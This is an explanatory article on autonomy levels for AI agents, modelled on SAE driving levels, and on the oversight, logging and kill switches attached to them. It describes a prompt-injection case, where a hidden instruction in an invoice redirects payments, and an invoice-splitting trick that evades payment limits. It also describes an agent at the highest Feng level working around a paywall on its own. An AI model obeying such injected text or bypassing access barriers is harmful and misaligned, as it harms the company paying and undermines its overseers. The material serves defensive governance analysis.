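# Autonomy levels L0 to L5 for AI agents, and the oversight, traceability and accountability attached to them

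## Driving levels and how AI agents work

An AI agent (or agentic AI system) is software built on one or more AI models that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides on a next step and acts through tools to reach a goal. Agents differ in how much they do before a person steps in. For example, one agent drafts a reply to a customer and waits for a person to approve it, while another sends the reply itself. An autonomy level grades this independence on a named scale. Several organisations have proposed such scales, including the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose proposal has six levels. They hope to use an agent's level to decide how closely people should watch it, what records to keep and who answers for what it does. No single scale has become the standard, and "Level 3" can mean different things on different scales.

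The pattern comes from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, sorts automated driving into six levels, from 0 to 5. SAE, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued the levels in January 2014. It adopted most of an earlier scale from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and added a top level. SAE produced the April 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

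### Who does what at each SAE level

The levels describe how a person and a machine divide one job. SAE International calls this job the dynamic driving task, meaning everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It has six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the road for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include deciding where to go and when, so route-navigation software does not raise a car's level.

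A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed it for, such as road type, weather, time of day, speed and area. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a defined military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The fallback is the response when something in the system fails or the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

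| SAE level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system fails | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system share it | Driver | Driver | Set conditions only |
| 2: partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions only |
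| 3: conditional driving automation | System | System | A person on standby | Set conditions only |
| 4: high driving automation | System | System | System | Set conditions only |
| 5: full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

SAE Level 0 includes automatic emergency braking, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. It also includes ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed without responding to anything outside the car. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, but not both at once. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front. At Level 2 the system controls both together, but it cannot recognise some events on the road, so the driver has to keep watching and correct the system.

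The driver's role changes most between SAE Levels 2 and 3. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, and the person in the driver's seat no longer has to supervise it. SAE International calls this person a fallback-ready user. For example, if a traffic-jam system meets a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the wheel. The standard compares being ready for this request to noticing a fire alarm, which doesn't require monitoring the alarm. The person must also react to obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a burst tyre.

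At SAE Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If the vehicle reaches the end of the motorway and the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the system performs the fallback itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping with its hazard lights on. SAE Level 5 differs from SAE Level 4 only in the conditions the system can handle. It can drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in any weather, that a typically skilled person could reasonably manage. In a white-out snowstorm it would pull over and wait, as a sensible driver would.

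### What an SAE level describes

SAE International assigns a level to the driving feature engaged at a given moment, not to the whole car. The same car might offer adaptive cruise control at SAE Level 1, motorway assistance at SAE Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at SAE Level 3 and valet parking at SAE Level 4, and its driver can still switch everything off and drive at SAE Level 0. The one near-exception is a vehicle designed for driverless operation on every trip, because its feature and the vehicle as a whole have the same level.

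SAE International describes the levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", and its document imposes no requirements. An engineer can use it to conclude that a feature is SAE Level 3 rather than Level 4 because it sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback, but not that the feature is unsafe or non-compliant. Words such as "driver" and "operate" may also have legal meanings that differ from their technical ones. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) note in *INSYTE*, a proposed framework for classifying AI systems, that some US states have nevertheless used the levels in legislation, which is how a level acquires legal force.

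The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on the roles the design intends for the person and the system. According to SAE International, no practicable set of tests could conclusively establish the level. Poor performance by the person or the system does not automatically change it. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel while an SAE Level 3 feature is engaged is still the fallback-ready user, although no longer capable of the role. Similarly, an SAE Level 5 feature that encounters one road it cannot manage is still Level 5.

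SAE International warns against reading its level numbers as a ranking. SAE Level 4 is not "better" than SAE Level 3, and there is no SAE Level 2.5. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have worked at SAE Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are so simple. An SAE Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is harder to engineer. An accurate description of a feature at SAE Levels 1 to 4 must give both its level and its operational design domain.

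The same document avoids the word "autonomous". SAE International objects that everyday usage has broadened it to mean little more than "automated". It adds that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands. Writers on AI agents still use the word, but in a more modest sense. Porter and colleagues use it for a system's capacity to achieve objectives independently of human operational control, and take no position on whether such a system has anything like a human mind. Autonomy in this sense is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement.

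### The loop inside an AI agent

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it covers. AI companies also define it differently. OpenAI emphasizes the result, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes the method, in which a large language model (an AI model that produces text) directs its own process and tool use. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from the computer science literature, the earliest from 1995, and read all seven as describing a system that perceives an environment and acts on it with some independence, towards some goal.

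A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory and lets its output call tools, which are functions that fetch outside information or change something outside the model. The software feeds the result of each call back to the model. The agent thus repeatedly takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out, a cycle called the observe-decide-act loop.

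Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent opens the invoice and looks up the matching order. The invoice is for £540 and the order is for £500, so the agent emails the supplier to query the difference. The supplier replies with a corrected invoice. The agent compares the figures again, finds that they match, and schedules the payment through the company's bank. The task took two rounds of the loop. A person set only the goal, and the agent chose each step based on the result of the previous one.

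A driving system also runs a loop of this kind, many times a second. But driving is a single task with a known list of parts, while an agent's task can be almost anything a user asks for. Anyone grading agents therefore has to ask which parts of the loop the software performs and which a person performs, instead of simply working through the columns of the SAE table.

### Grading each stage separately

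Engineers were asking that question long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance, particularly through supervisory control, where a human operator oversees a machine that does part of the work unaided. Later scales descend from their ten-level scale of automation, although Porter and colleagues trace a forerunner to factories in the 1950s. These scales usually have a single dimension. A system's level rises as the operator does less, and at the top level the operator is not involved at all.

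Sheridan later revised the ladder with two colleagues. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this choice important because automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them.

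The four functions fit the agent's loop closely. Acquiring and analysing information make up the "observe" stage, and the other two correspond to "decide" and "act". The company in the example might let its agent read invoices and compare them with orders unaided, recommend a payment for a clerk to decide on, and then carry out the clerk's decision. In the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, this arrangement has high automation in three functions and low automation in one. A single ladder would give the whole arrangement one number, perhaps somewhere in the middle, and that number would not show which function the clerk had kept.

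The SAE table also treats steering, watching and taking over separately, but SAE International allows only six combinations and gives each a number. This works because the combinations follow a natural order in driving, where a system that cannot watch the road cannot handle its own failures. Other industries have kept the stages separate. Porter and colleagues report that SESAR, an air traffic management programme, turned the four functions into a taxonomy with numbered levels for each.

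The telecommunications industry provides a precedent in software. TM Forum, an industry association, grades autonomous networks on six levels, L0 to L5, like the SAE scale. The higher the level, the less human operation the network needs. TM Forum also grades each stage of the loop, so an operator can see which stages still depend on its staff.

### Autonomy and capability, oversight and traceability

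Autonomy is different from capability, which is what a system is technically able to do, whether or not anyone allows it to. Two companies could install the same invoice agent, with the same model and the same access to the bank. One might let it pay any invoice that matches an order, while the other holds every payment until a clerk has looked at it. The agents have the same capability but different permitted autonomy, which is the autonomy that an organisation authorises a system to exercise in a given use. A system can also be autonomous with little capability, like a simple script that pays the rent on the first of each month without anyone's help but can do almost nothing else.

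Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar separation, grading autonomy and efficacy on different scales. They adapt the SAE levels into six grades of autonomy, from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. Efficacy depends on what an agent can bring about in its environment and how much that environment matters to people. A financial adviser that can only recommend trades has less efficacy than one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Both may use the same model, since much depends on the tools developers attach to it.

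SAE levels depend on what a driving feature is designed to do, regardless of what it is allowed to do. According to SAE International, a feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 on a test vehicle, even while a test driver has to supervise it on public roads. SAE International also says that a car that can drive on every road in the United States can still count as Level 5 if the law keeps it out of Canada and Mexico. Anyone who applies similar levels to AI agents has to specify whether a level describes what the agent can do or what its owner lets it do.

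Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, approve, correct or stop what a system does. One is an approval gate, a technical control that holds a proposed action until a person approves it. Another is escalation, in which the agent hands a decision to a person when it reaches a set limit, such as any invoice above £10,000. Porter and colleagues also distinguish a system that needs nobody to intervene from one that needs nobody to watch it constantly. The difference matters at SAE Level 3, where the person may stop watching but must still step in on request.

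Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did, on what information, under whose authority and with which version. A system can have oversight without traceability, or the reverse. A clerk may approve every payment on a screen that stores nothing, and six months later nobody can establish which figures the clerk saw. Another company's agent may pay invoices overnight with no one watching, while the software records each document the agent opened, the rule that allowed the payment and the model version in use. If that agent pays the £540 by mistake, its owner can find out how it happened, but only after the money has gone.

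## Six levels for AI agents: the Cloud Security Alliance proposal

In January 2026 Jim Reavis, co-founder and chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, proposed six levels of autonomy for AI agents, modelled on the SAE scale. SAE International attaches no requirements to its levels, but in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) Reavis suggests controls for each level and asks for more senior approval and more frequent review as an agent gains independence.

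Reavis wanted a common vocabulary because companies use the term "AI agent" both for a chatbot that suggests replies for a person to check and for a system that changes live software without asking anyone. A board or an insurer that hears only the word "agent" cannot tell which risk it is taking on. He estimates that most organisations deploying agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy and no technical means of enforcing limits on it. This is a rough estimate, based on conversations with practitioners and on surveys he does not name.

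Reavis offered the levels as "an invitation to a conversation rather than a finished proposal". He asked readers whether the idea was worth developing and whether three levels might work as well as six. The label "CSA L3" is therefore shorthand for Level 3 on his scale, not an official grade.

### What each level permits and requires

The levels differ mainly in what a person approves. At CSA L0 the AI takes no actions, so there is nothing to approve. At CSA L1 a person approves each action, at CSA L2 a plan that covers many actions, and at CSA L3 only the limits within which the agent makes its own decisions. At CSA L4 senior leaders approve the deployment as a whole and staff then watch for trouble. At CSA L5 the agent also sets its own goals. Reavis attaches the following duties:

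| CSA level | Controls | Logs | Sign-off | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | Checks on output quality; protection against information leaks | None given | None given | None given |
| L1: assisted | Approval gate before every action | None given | Business owner | Yearly |
| L2: supervised | Safeguards that keep the agent within its plan; progress monitoring; ways to pause, cancel and roll back | None given | Manager and security team | None given |
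| L3: conditional | Machine-readable limits; technical enforcement; escalation | All decisions the agent makes alone | Formal review board | None given |
| L4: high autonomy | Continuous monitoring; detection of unusual behaviour; kill switch | All actions, and who or what took them | Executives, who accept the risk in writing | Weekly |
| L5: full autonomy | Adequate controls do not exist yet | None given | None given | None given |

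The scale has gaps that matter to anyone who wants to use it as a rulebook. Reavis gives a review interval for only two levels and asks for logs at only two. Much of the rest is tentative. For example, he writes that a CSA L1 system "might" need only the business owner's approval. His firmest demand is that senior leaders understand and accept the risks of a CSA L4 agent before anyone switches it on.

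As an illustration, suppose a company uses an agent to handle 200 supplier invoices a day. Someone or something has to enter each invoice in the accounts and schedule a payment for it. Twenty of the invoices contain a mistake and also require an email to the supplier, who sends a corrected version the same day. The entries, scheduled payments and emails add up to 420 actions a day. Thirty of the invoices are for more than $1,000.

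At CSA L0, the agent reads the invoices, compares them with the orders and points out the 20 mistakes. A clerk performs all 420 actions. The agent can still do harm by giving bad advice or revealing confidential prices, so Reavis's controls for this level concern output quality and leaks.

At CSA L1, the agent prepares every entry, email and payment and queues it for the clerk, who approves, changes or rejects each one. This requires 420 human decisions a day, which take seven hours at one minute each. The clerk no longer has to type anything but still spends most of the working day on invoices.

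At CSA L2, the clerk approves plans instead. If the agent groups the invoices into four batches of 50, the clerk makes four decisions a day. How much each decision covers depends on the wording of the plan. Suppose a supplier answers a query with a corrected invoice for a different amount. The agent can pay it if the plan allows payment of any corrected invoice that matches its order, but if the plan lists exact amounts, the clerk has a fifth decision to make.

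At CSA L3, the company lets the agent pay any invoice up to $1,000 and requires it to escalate larger ones. Reavis uses the same limit as an example for expenses. The agent pays 170 invoices alone and sends 30 to the clerk, who decides on each one. The clerk makes more decisions than at CSA L2, despite the higher level, because at CSA L2 a person approves all 200 payments in batches of 50. Nobody approves the 170 smaller payments at CSA L3 except by setting the limit, and they could total $170,000 a day without any of them exceeding it.

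Reavis proposes a layer of software that compares each proposed action with the agent's limits. It then allows the action, blocks it and records the attempt, or sends it to a person. He argues that a written policy is meaningless without such a mechanism. If the agent's bank login allows payments of any amount, a $1,000 limit in its instructions can't block a larger payment.

At CSA L4, nobody approves invoices in advance. Staff watch for signs of trouble, such as a sudden tripling of payments to one supplier, and can stop the agent with a kill switch. How many decisions people make depends on how many alarms there are. The agent handles 1,000 invoices in the five-day week between reviews. Reavis's own examples for this level are security monitoring and managing cloud computing capacity. He asks whether any AI should have this much autonomy over financial transactions, and leaves each organisation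 to answer.

At CSA L5, the agent might decide to pay suppliers late to save cash, or rewrite the rule that determines which invoices it queries. Reavis includes this level mainly to mark the end of the scale. He considers it unsuitable for companies today and advises anyone interested to treat it as a research question.

### What the log has to show

Reavis calls for comprehensive logs at CSA L3 and CSA L4 but does not list their contents. The definition of traceability helps identify them. At every level, the log should include the documents the agent read and the version of its model. It should also record the authority behind a payment, which takes a different form at each level.

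| CSA level | Human decisions a day | Authority for a $540 payment | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 420 | The clerk's approval of that payment | The agent's proposal, what the clerk saw, the clerk's name and answer, any change, and the payment that followed |
| L2 | 4 | The clerk's approval of the batch | The exact plan, who approved it, which part of it covers each payment, and any pause or rollback |
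| L3 | 30 | The $1,000 limit | The limit in force that day, who set it and the result of the check; for larger invoices, the clerk's answer |
| L4 | Depends on alarms | The executives' decision to deploy the agent | Which agent made the payment, any alarm, who responded and how quickly |

At CSA L0 the clerk makes the payment, so the accounts system already records who did it. The log should still include the agent's advice, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether the clerk made a mistake or followed a bad recommendation. At CSA L5 the log would also have to record every change the agent made to its own goals and rules, because the agent might have removed a limit that applied the day before.

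Many companies could not produce such records today. In *AI agents behave like users, but don't follow the same rules* (2026), the news site Help Net Security describes an Alliance survey of how organisations secure their agents. Companies often could not determine what an agent had done, what it had accessed, under which authorisation or at whose request. Shared accounts are part of the reason. If three agents use the same login to the accounting system, the log will show which login made a payment but not which agent. Respondents also said that approving financial transactions still required human oversight, a view closer to CSA L1 or L2 than to CSA L4.

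### The Alliance's other scale

The Alliance has shown no sign of adopting Reavis's six levels. A "v2" document from its Labs is labeled unofficial and AI-assisted. The Alliance's other publications have since promoted a different, four-level scale.

It appeared in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published on the Alliance's website five days after Reavis's article. In April 2026 the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit the Alliance launched for AI security and safety, announced an agreement to take over stewardship of the framework from Josh Woodruff, who continues to lead its development. In June the Alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which builds on the same four levels and was marked as open for peer review.

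The levels are named after jobs. An Intern may only read and report. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out once a person has approved them. A Senior acts within limits and tells people afterwards, and a Principal runs a whole area of work and escalates only unusual cases. Intern and Junior correspond roughly to CSA L0 and L1, but none of the levels matches CSA L2, where a person approves a whole plan. People exercise "strategic oversight only" over a Principal, which is almost exactly how Reavis describes CSA L5, the level he thinks no company should deploy. However, a Principal must stay within its approved area, whereas a CSA L5 agent can choose its own goals.

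Unlike Reavis's proposal, the four-level framework also requires an agent to earn each promotion. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so it needs at least 14 weeks to become a Principal. For each promotion, it must pass security checks and have no critical incidents on its record. The technical and business owners approve every promotion. The security team must also approve promotions to Senior, and a risk committee must also approve promotions to Principal. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

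An agent must also be right more than 95% of the time to become a Senior and more than 99% to become a Principal. An agent handling 200 invoices a day could therefore get up to nine wrong each day and still meet the first threshold, or one wrong and still meet the second. These percentages count every error equally, although one large payment to a fraudster could do far more harm than nine entries under the wrong heading. The rule about critical incidents only partly makes up for this, because it takes effect after the damage.

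The Cloud Security Alliance illustrates the framework with an unnamed healthcare IT team. The team started with a read-only agent after a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many permissions. It later let the agent propose fixes, and people approved more than 95% of them without changes. The account ends while people still approve every action, so it provides no evidence of how such an agent behaves as a Senior or a Principal.

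### How far the comparison with driving holds

SAE Level 3 and CSA L3 look alike. In both, the system works alone within limits, and a person does not have to watch it but must respond when it requests help.

The differences begin when the system reaches a limit. An SAE Level 3 feature has to keep driving during the handover, whereas a CSA L3 agent pauses and asks for guidance. An invoice for $1,400 can wait until the clerk returns from lunch. The clerk then answers one question, rather than taking over the whole job as a driver does, and the agent carries on with the other invoices. Reavis asks for a robust escalation process but does not say how quickly a person must answer. Response time hardly matters for invoices, but it would matter a great deal for an agent defending a network against an attack in progress.

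SAE and CSA levels also differ in who sets the limits. The manufacturer sets a driving feature's operational design domain, but at CSA L3 the organisation that uses the agent sets the limits, and it can raise one from $1,000 to $5,000 in an afternoon. Unlike an SAE level, a CSA level therefore describes how much autonomy the agent is permitted.

Some failures trigger no request for help. SAE International still expects an SAE Level 3 user to react to the obvious ones, but Reavis gives the person at CSA L3 no similar duty. If the agent misreads a $190 invoice as $910, the payment is still under the limit, so the agent alerts no one. The enforcement software also misses the error because it checks the amount the agent proposes to pay, not the amount the company owes.

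An SAE Level 4 car needs nobody on standby, but a CSA Level 4 agent needs people who monitor it, possibly around the clock, and who can stop it immediately. In this respect the agent is closer to SAE Level 2. A manager who knows the car levels could easily conclude, contrary to Reavis's recommendation, that a Level 4 agent needs no supervision.

CSA L5 has no real equivalent in driving automation. A CSA L5 agent sets its own goals, whereas even in an SAE Level 5 car the passenger chooses the destination.

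Other scales adapt the car levels differently. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposes six levels for robots and software that work alongside people. At Mirsky L3, a system has full autonomy in some conditions and decides when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that closes a wound but calls the surgeon if the wound bleeds unexpectedly. This is closer to SAE Level 3 than Reavis's L3 is, because the person takes over the work. Mirsky L0 includes a factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence of movements even when the part it should pick up is missing. That arm acts without human approval, so it would not qualify for CSA L0, where the AI takes no actions.

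Reavis also draws a lesson from driving that the SAE document only partly supports. He credits the SAE levels with helping people to define liability, organise insurance and write regulations, and he wants a scale for agents to do the same. But lawmakers and insurers have to add any duties to the SAE levels, whereas Reavis combines description and duties in one scale. This makes some agents hard to classify. For example, an agent that pays invoices without approval, limits or monitoring could be a CSA L1 agent with a missing approval gate or a CSA L4 agent with missing monitoring. Reavis recognises part of the difficulty when he asks how an auditor would verify that a system operates at the level its owner claims.

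### Open-ended tasks and irreversible actions

The SAE levels depend on the driving task, the operational design domain and the minimal risk condition. Similar levels for agents can work only if each of these has a substitute.

The nearest substitute for the driving task is a list of permitted actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's four-level framework requires every agent to have a documented purpose and explicit lists of the resources it may use and the actions it may take. The invoice agent's list would be short: read invoices and orders, make entries in the accounts, email suppliers and schedule payments. A list is much less useful for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because "run code" covers almost anything a computer can do. Reavis therefore suggests that such agents may need an isolated environment, caps on computing resources and checks on their output, whatever their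 level.

Reavis's limits at CSA L3 take the place of the operational design domain. They can restrict the type of action, the systems the agent may touch or the amount of money involved. These limits all restrict what the agent does, while an operational design domain mostly describes the conditions in which a car can drive safely. Conditions matter for an invoice agent too, because it may work well with typed invoices in English and dollars but badly with handwritten ones in another currency. A complete description would have to specify which documents the agent can handle, and the agent or other software would have to detect documents outside that range.

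Some of those documents may come from people who want to deceive the agent. A fraudster could hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to send future payments to a new bank account. Security specialists call this prompt injection, where the agent follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as information. The four-level framework requires checks for it. Unlike fog, which does not adapt to get past a car's sensors, a fraudster can also work around limits. One who learns about the $1,000 limit can send four invoices for $900 instead of one for $3,600. A limit on each payment cannot prevent this, so the framework also limits the number of operations in a given period and their combined effect, such as a daily total for each supplier.

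The safe stop is the hardest part to translate to AI agents. In Reavis's proposal, staff can pause or cancel a plan at CSA L2 and return to a checkpoint (a saved earlier state). A CSA L3 agent pauses when it reaches a limit, and a CSA L4 agent has a kill switch. The four-level framework requires a manual kill switch that works in less than a second, and calls for the ability to undo an agent's actions "where possible".

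A kill switch prevents the agent's next action but doesn't undo its last one, which is often impossible to undo. The company can correct a wrong entry in its accounts, but it can't unsend an email that showed one supplier another supplier's prices, and it may never recover money from a fraudster. Stopping can also cause a new mistake, because a half-finished payment isn't stable in the way a car parked on the shoulder is. If the agent halts after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, it may find the invoice apparently unpaid when it restarts and pay it again.

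When nobody can undo an action, the safeguard has to come before it. A person can approve the action first, as at CSA L1, or the company can build in a delay. For example, if the agent schedules all its payments for five o'clock, staff have until then to cancel any that look wrong. A delay works for paying invoices, but not for shutting out an intruder, which the agent has to do immediately.

Reavis also considers an agent that normally works at CSA L3 but drops to CSA L1 when something unusual happens. This is close to a safe stop, with work continuing under closer supervision. In the invoice example, the clerk's workload would jump from 30 to 420 decisions a day, possibly during a security incident, so a company that relies on this fallback needs people who can step in at short notice.

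### One level or several

The invoice agent can read a thousand documents without doing much harm, but one wrong payment may be irreversible. A single autonomy level doesn't show this difference. Critics made a similar point long before anyone applied such levels to AI agents. In a 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop using levels of autonomy. The board argued that levels focus attention on the computer, although success depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It added that one system can be at several levels at once, because people may control some of its functions while software handles others.

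Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe criticised the SAE levels in a 2020 article, *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They argued that the levels suggest steady progress towards full autonomy, and so draw attention away from the roads, rules and people that every self-driving car depends on. SAE International warns against reading the levels as a ranking, but that is easy to forget when they are numbered from zero to five. The risk is smaller at the top of Reavis's scale, because he tells companies not to deploy CSA L5.

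Reavis accepts that autonomy alone does not determine risk. In the Alliance's existing method for scoring AI risk, autonomy is one of four factors, alongside the importance of the system, its access permissions and how far any damage could spread. He therefore proposes a matrix of autonomy levels and capabilities, with controls for each combination. For financial transactions, he suggests approval of each transaction at CSA L1, limits on batches at CSA L2, and limits on amounts and suppliers at CSA L3. He fills in only a few cells, so an accounts department would find guidance on payments but none on emails to suppliers.

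The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation for software security, also uses a grid, but it compares six types of deployment, AT0 to AT5, with four levels of governance, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026). AT0 covers AI tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge, and AT5 covers agents that a company builds itself. Red cells mark combinations in which governance is too weak for the deployment. The AT types do not measure autonomy, although they are also numbered from 0 to 5. For example, an invoice agent that a company built itself is AT5 even if a clerk approves every payment. A company can use the grid to see whether it lacks the governance for the agents it has, but not to decide how much independence to give them.

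Reavis leaves open whether a system could have CSA L3 autonomy for some actions and CSA L1 for others without making the scheme unwieldy. Security practitioners have since developed this idea by setting a separate level for each kind of action. They distinguish reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, because mistakes in each have different costs and are not equally easy to undo. Applied to the invoice agent, with CSA levels and the same illustrative figures, the result might look like this:

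| Kind of action | What a mistake can do | Possible level for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Changes nothing, but broad access can expose confidential data | CSA L3: reads invoices and orders, but no staff records |
| Writing | Leaves a wrong entry, which staff can correct once they notice it | CSA L3: enters invoices in the accounts |
| Sending | Reveals or promises something in a message that nobody can unsend | CSA L1: a clerk approves each email |
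| Spending | Uses up money before anyone looks | CSA L3: pays invoices up to $1,000 |
| Deleting | Destroys records, perhaps permanently | CSA L0: recommends deletions but cannot make them |

This arrangement needs 50 human decisions a day, 20 for emails and 30 for large payments, plus any deletions. At CSA L1, the clerk would have to approve all 420 actions, but here the clerk still sees every message before it leaves the company. Software can often enforce these distinctions. Some email services, for instance, have separate permissions for reading and sending messages. The practitioners' version also names an accountable person for each workflow and gives every grant of autonomy an expiry date. The expiry dates would supply the review intervals that Reavis leaves out at CSA L2 and CSA L3.

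Setting a separate level for each kind of action addresses the Defense Science Board's objection that one system can be at several levels at once. It takes more work, since a company with 30 workflows would have up to 150 levels to set and keep up to date. The five kinds of action also still affect one another. An agent that reads a fraudulent invoice may then pay it, so a company that lets its agent read documents from strangers has reason to set a lower level for spending, even if the agent has never made a wrong payment. Separate levels do not address the board's other objection, about how well people and computers work together. The table assigns the clerk 20 emails a day to approve, but the clerk may miss a bad one without enough time and information.

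## Autonomy as a choice: the Washington and ExxonMobil scales

A company can decide how much autonomy to permit an agent without changing the agent's model or tools, as in the invoice example. Two groups of researchers have built scales around that decision.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) of the University of Washington argue that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by its developer, separate from what the agent is capable of. Their scale has five levels. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil and gas company ExxonMobil, assesses what an agent can do and then decides how much of it to allow. In this approach, the organisation that uses the agent makes the decision, rather than the developer.

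### The user's role at each Feng level

Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role, and they describe the same agent at all five levels to show that its abilities can stay the same from one level to the next. The agent can operate a computer's screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. At each level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

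| Feng level and user's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L1: operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code while the user does the research | Plans the work; calls on the agent, or approves its suggestions, before it acts |
| L2: collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads reports while the user analyses the data | Edits the agent's work; can take over any part of it at any time |
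| L3: consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking which topics to explore further | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4: approver | Chooses the sources, the data and a report format, then asks the user to confirm the format | Decides beforehand which actions need approval; approves or rejects them |
| L5: observer | Produces the whole report without asking anything | Reads the activity log; can shut the agent down |

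The levels differ in what happens when the agent meets an obstacle, such as an article behind a paywall. At Feng L2 the agent reports the paywall, and the user decides whether to get the article or skip it. At Feng L3 it asks the user for the missing login. At Feng L4 it also asks for a login but otherwise ignores articles it can't open. At Feng L5 it works around the paywall by itself.

Feng L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent does most of the work at both. At Feng L3, the agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while at Feng L4 it might choose a casual document with bullet points and ask the user only to approve or reject that choice. The user loses a different kind of control between Feng L2 and L3, because they may no longer be able to edit the agent's work directly.

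The Feng scale does not match the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) scale. An agent that needs approval for every action is at Level 1 on both, but an agent that works alone and asks only about risky actions is at Feng L4 and roughly CSA L3. Feng L5 is closer to CSA L4 than to CSA L5, because the user still sets the agent's task. The role names can also mislead. Lassiter and Bent compare the Feng scale, in which the "consultant" is the user, with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which the "consultant" is the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it.

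Feng and colleagues define the "user" on their scale as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, so the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent could operate at Feng L4 with the chatbot granting every approval, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. A Feng level therefore describes human oversight only if the user is human.

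A human approver may not provide much oversight either. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at Feng L4, and leave the question open. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Commenting on a plan is closer to the consultant's role at Feng L3, so people may use more judgement as consultants than as approvers. The comparison is rough, since most single actions are probably routine and a plan offers more to disagree with. The figures also come from Anthropic's explanation of why it was replacing many approval requests with an automated check.

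Some users may want a mixture of the five roles. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults, who considered 45 situations from daily life and work. They distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out, how closely they wanted to work with it, how far it should lead, and who should have the final say. A user could want the agent to do nearly all the economic research, as at Feng L4, but still decide what the report concludes. The Feng scale combines these four preferences into one role, although a user at Feng L4 can still express some of them separately by choosing which actions need approval.

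Other writers have adopted the levels, sometimes with changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them in a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts them for public bodies and other regulated organisations, but its Level 5 observer can intervene in the agent's work, whereas the observer at Feng L5 can only watch the agent or shut it down.

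### Certificates for the chosen level

If developers choose an agent's autonomy level, other people need to know which level they chose and whether the agent stays within it. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate covers one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment.

An independent body would issue the certificate, such as a government agency like the UK AI Security Institute, a company, or a non-profit like METR, which evaluates AI models. The developer would give this body a working agent to test in private, along with an "autonomy case", the developer's argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. Feng and colleagues borrow the idea from safety cases, in which a developer sets out the objectives a system must meet to be safe, the evidence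 that it meets them and the conditions under which the argument holds.

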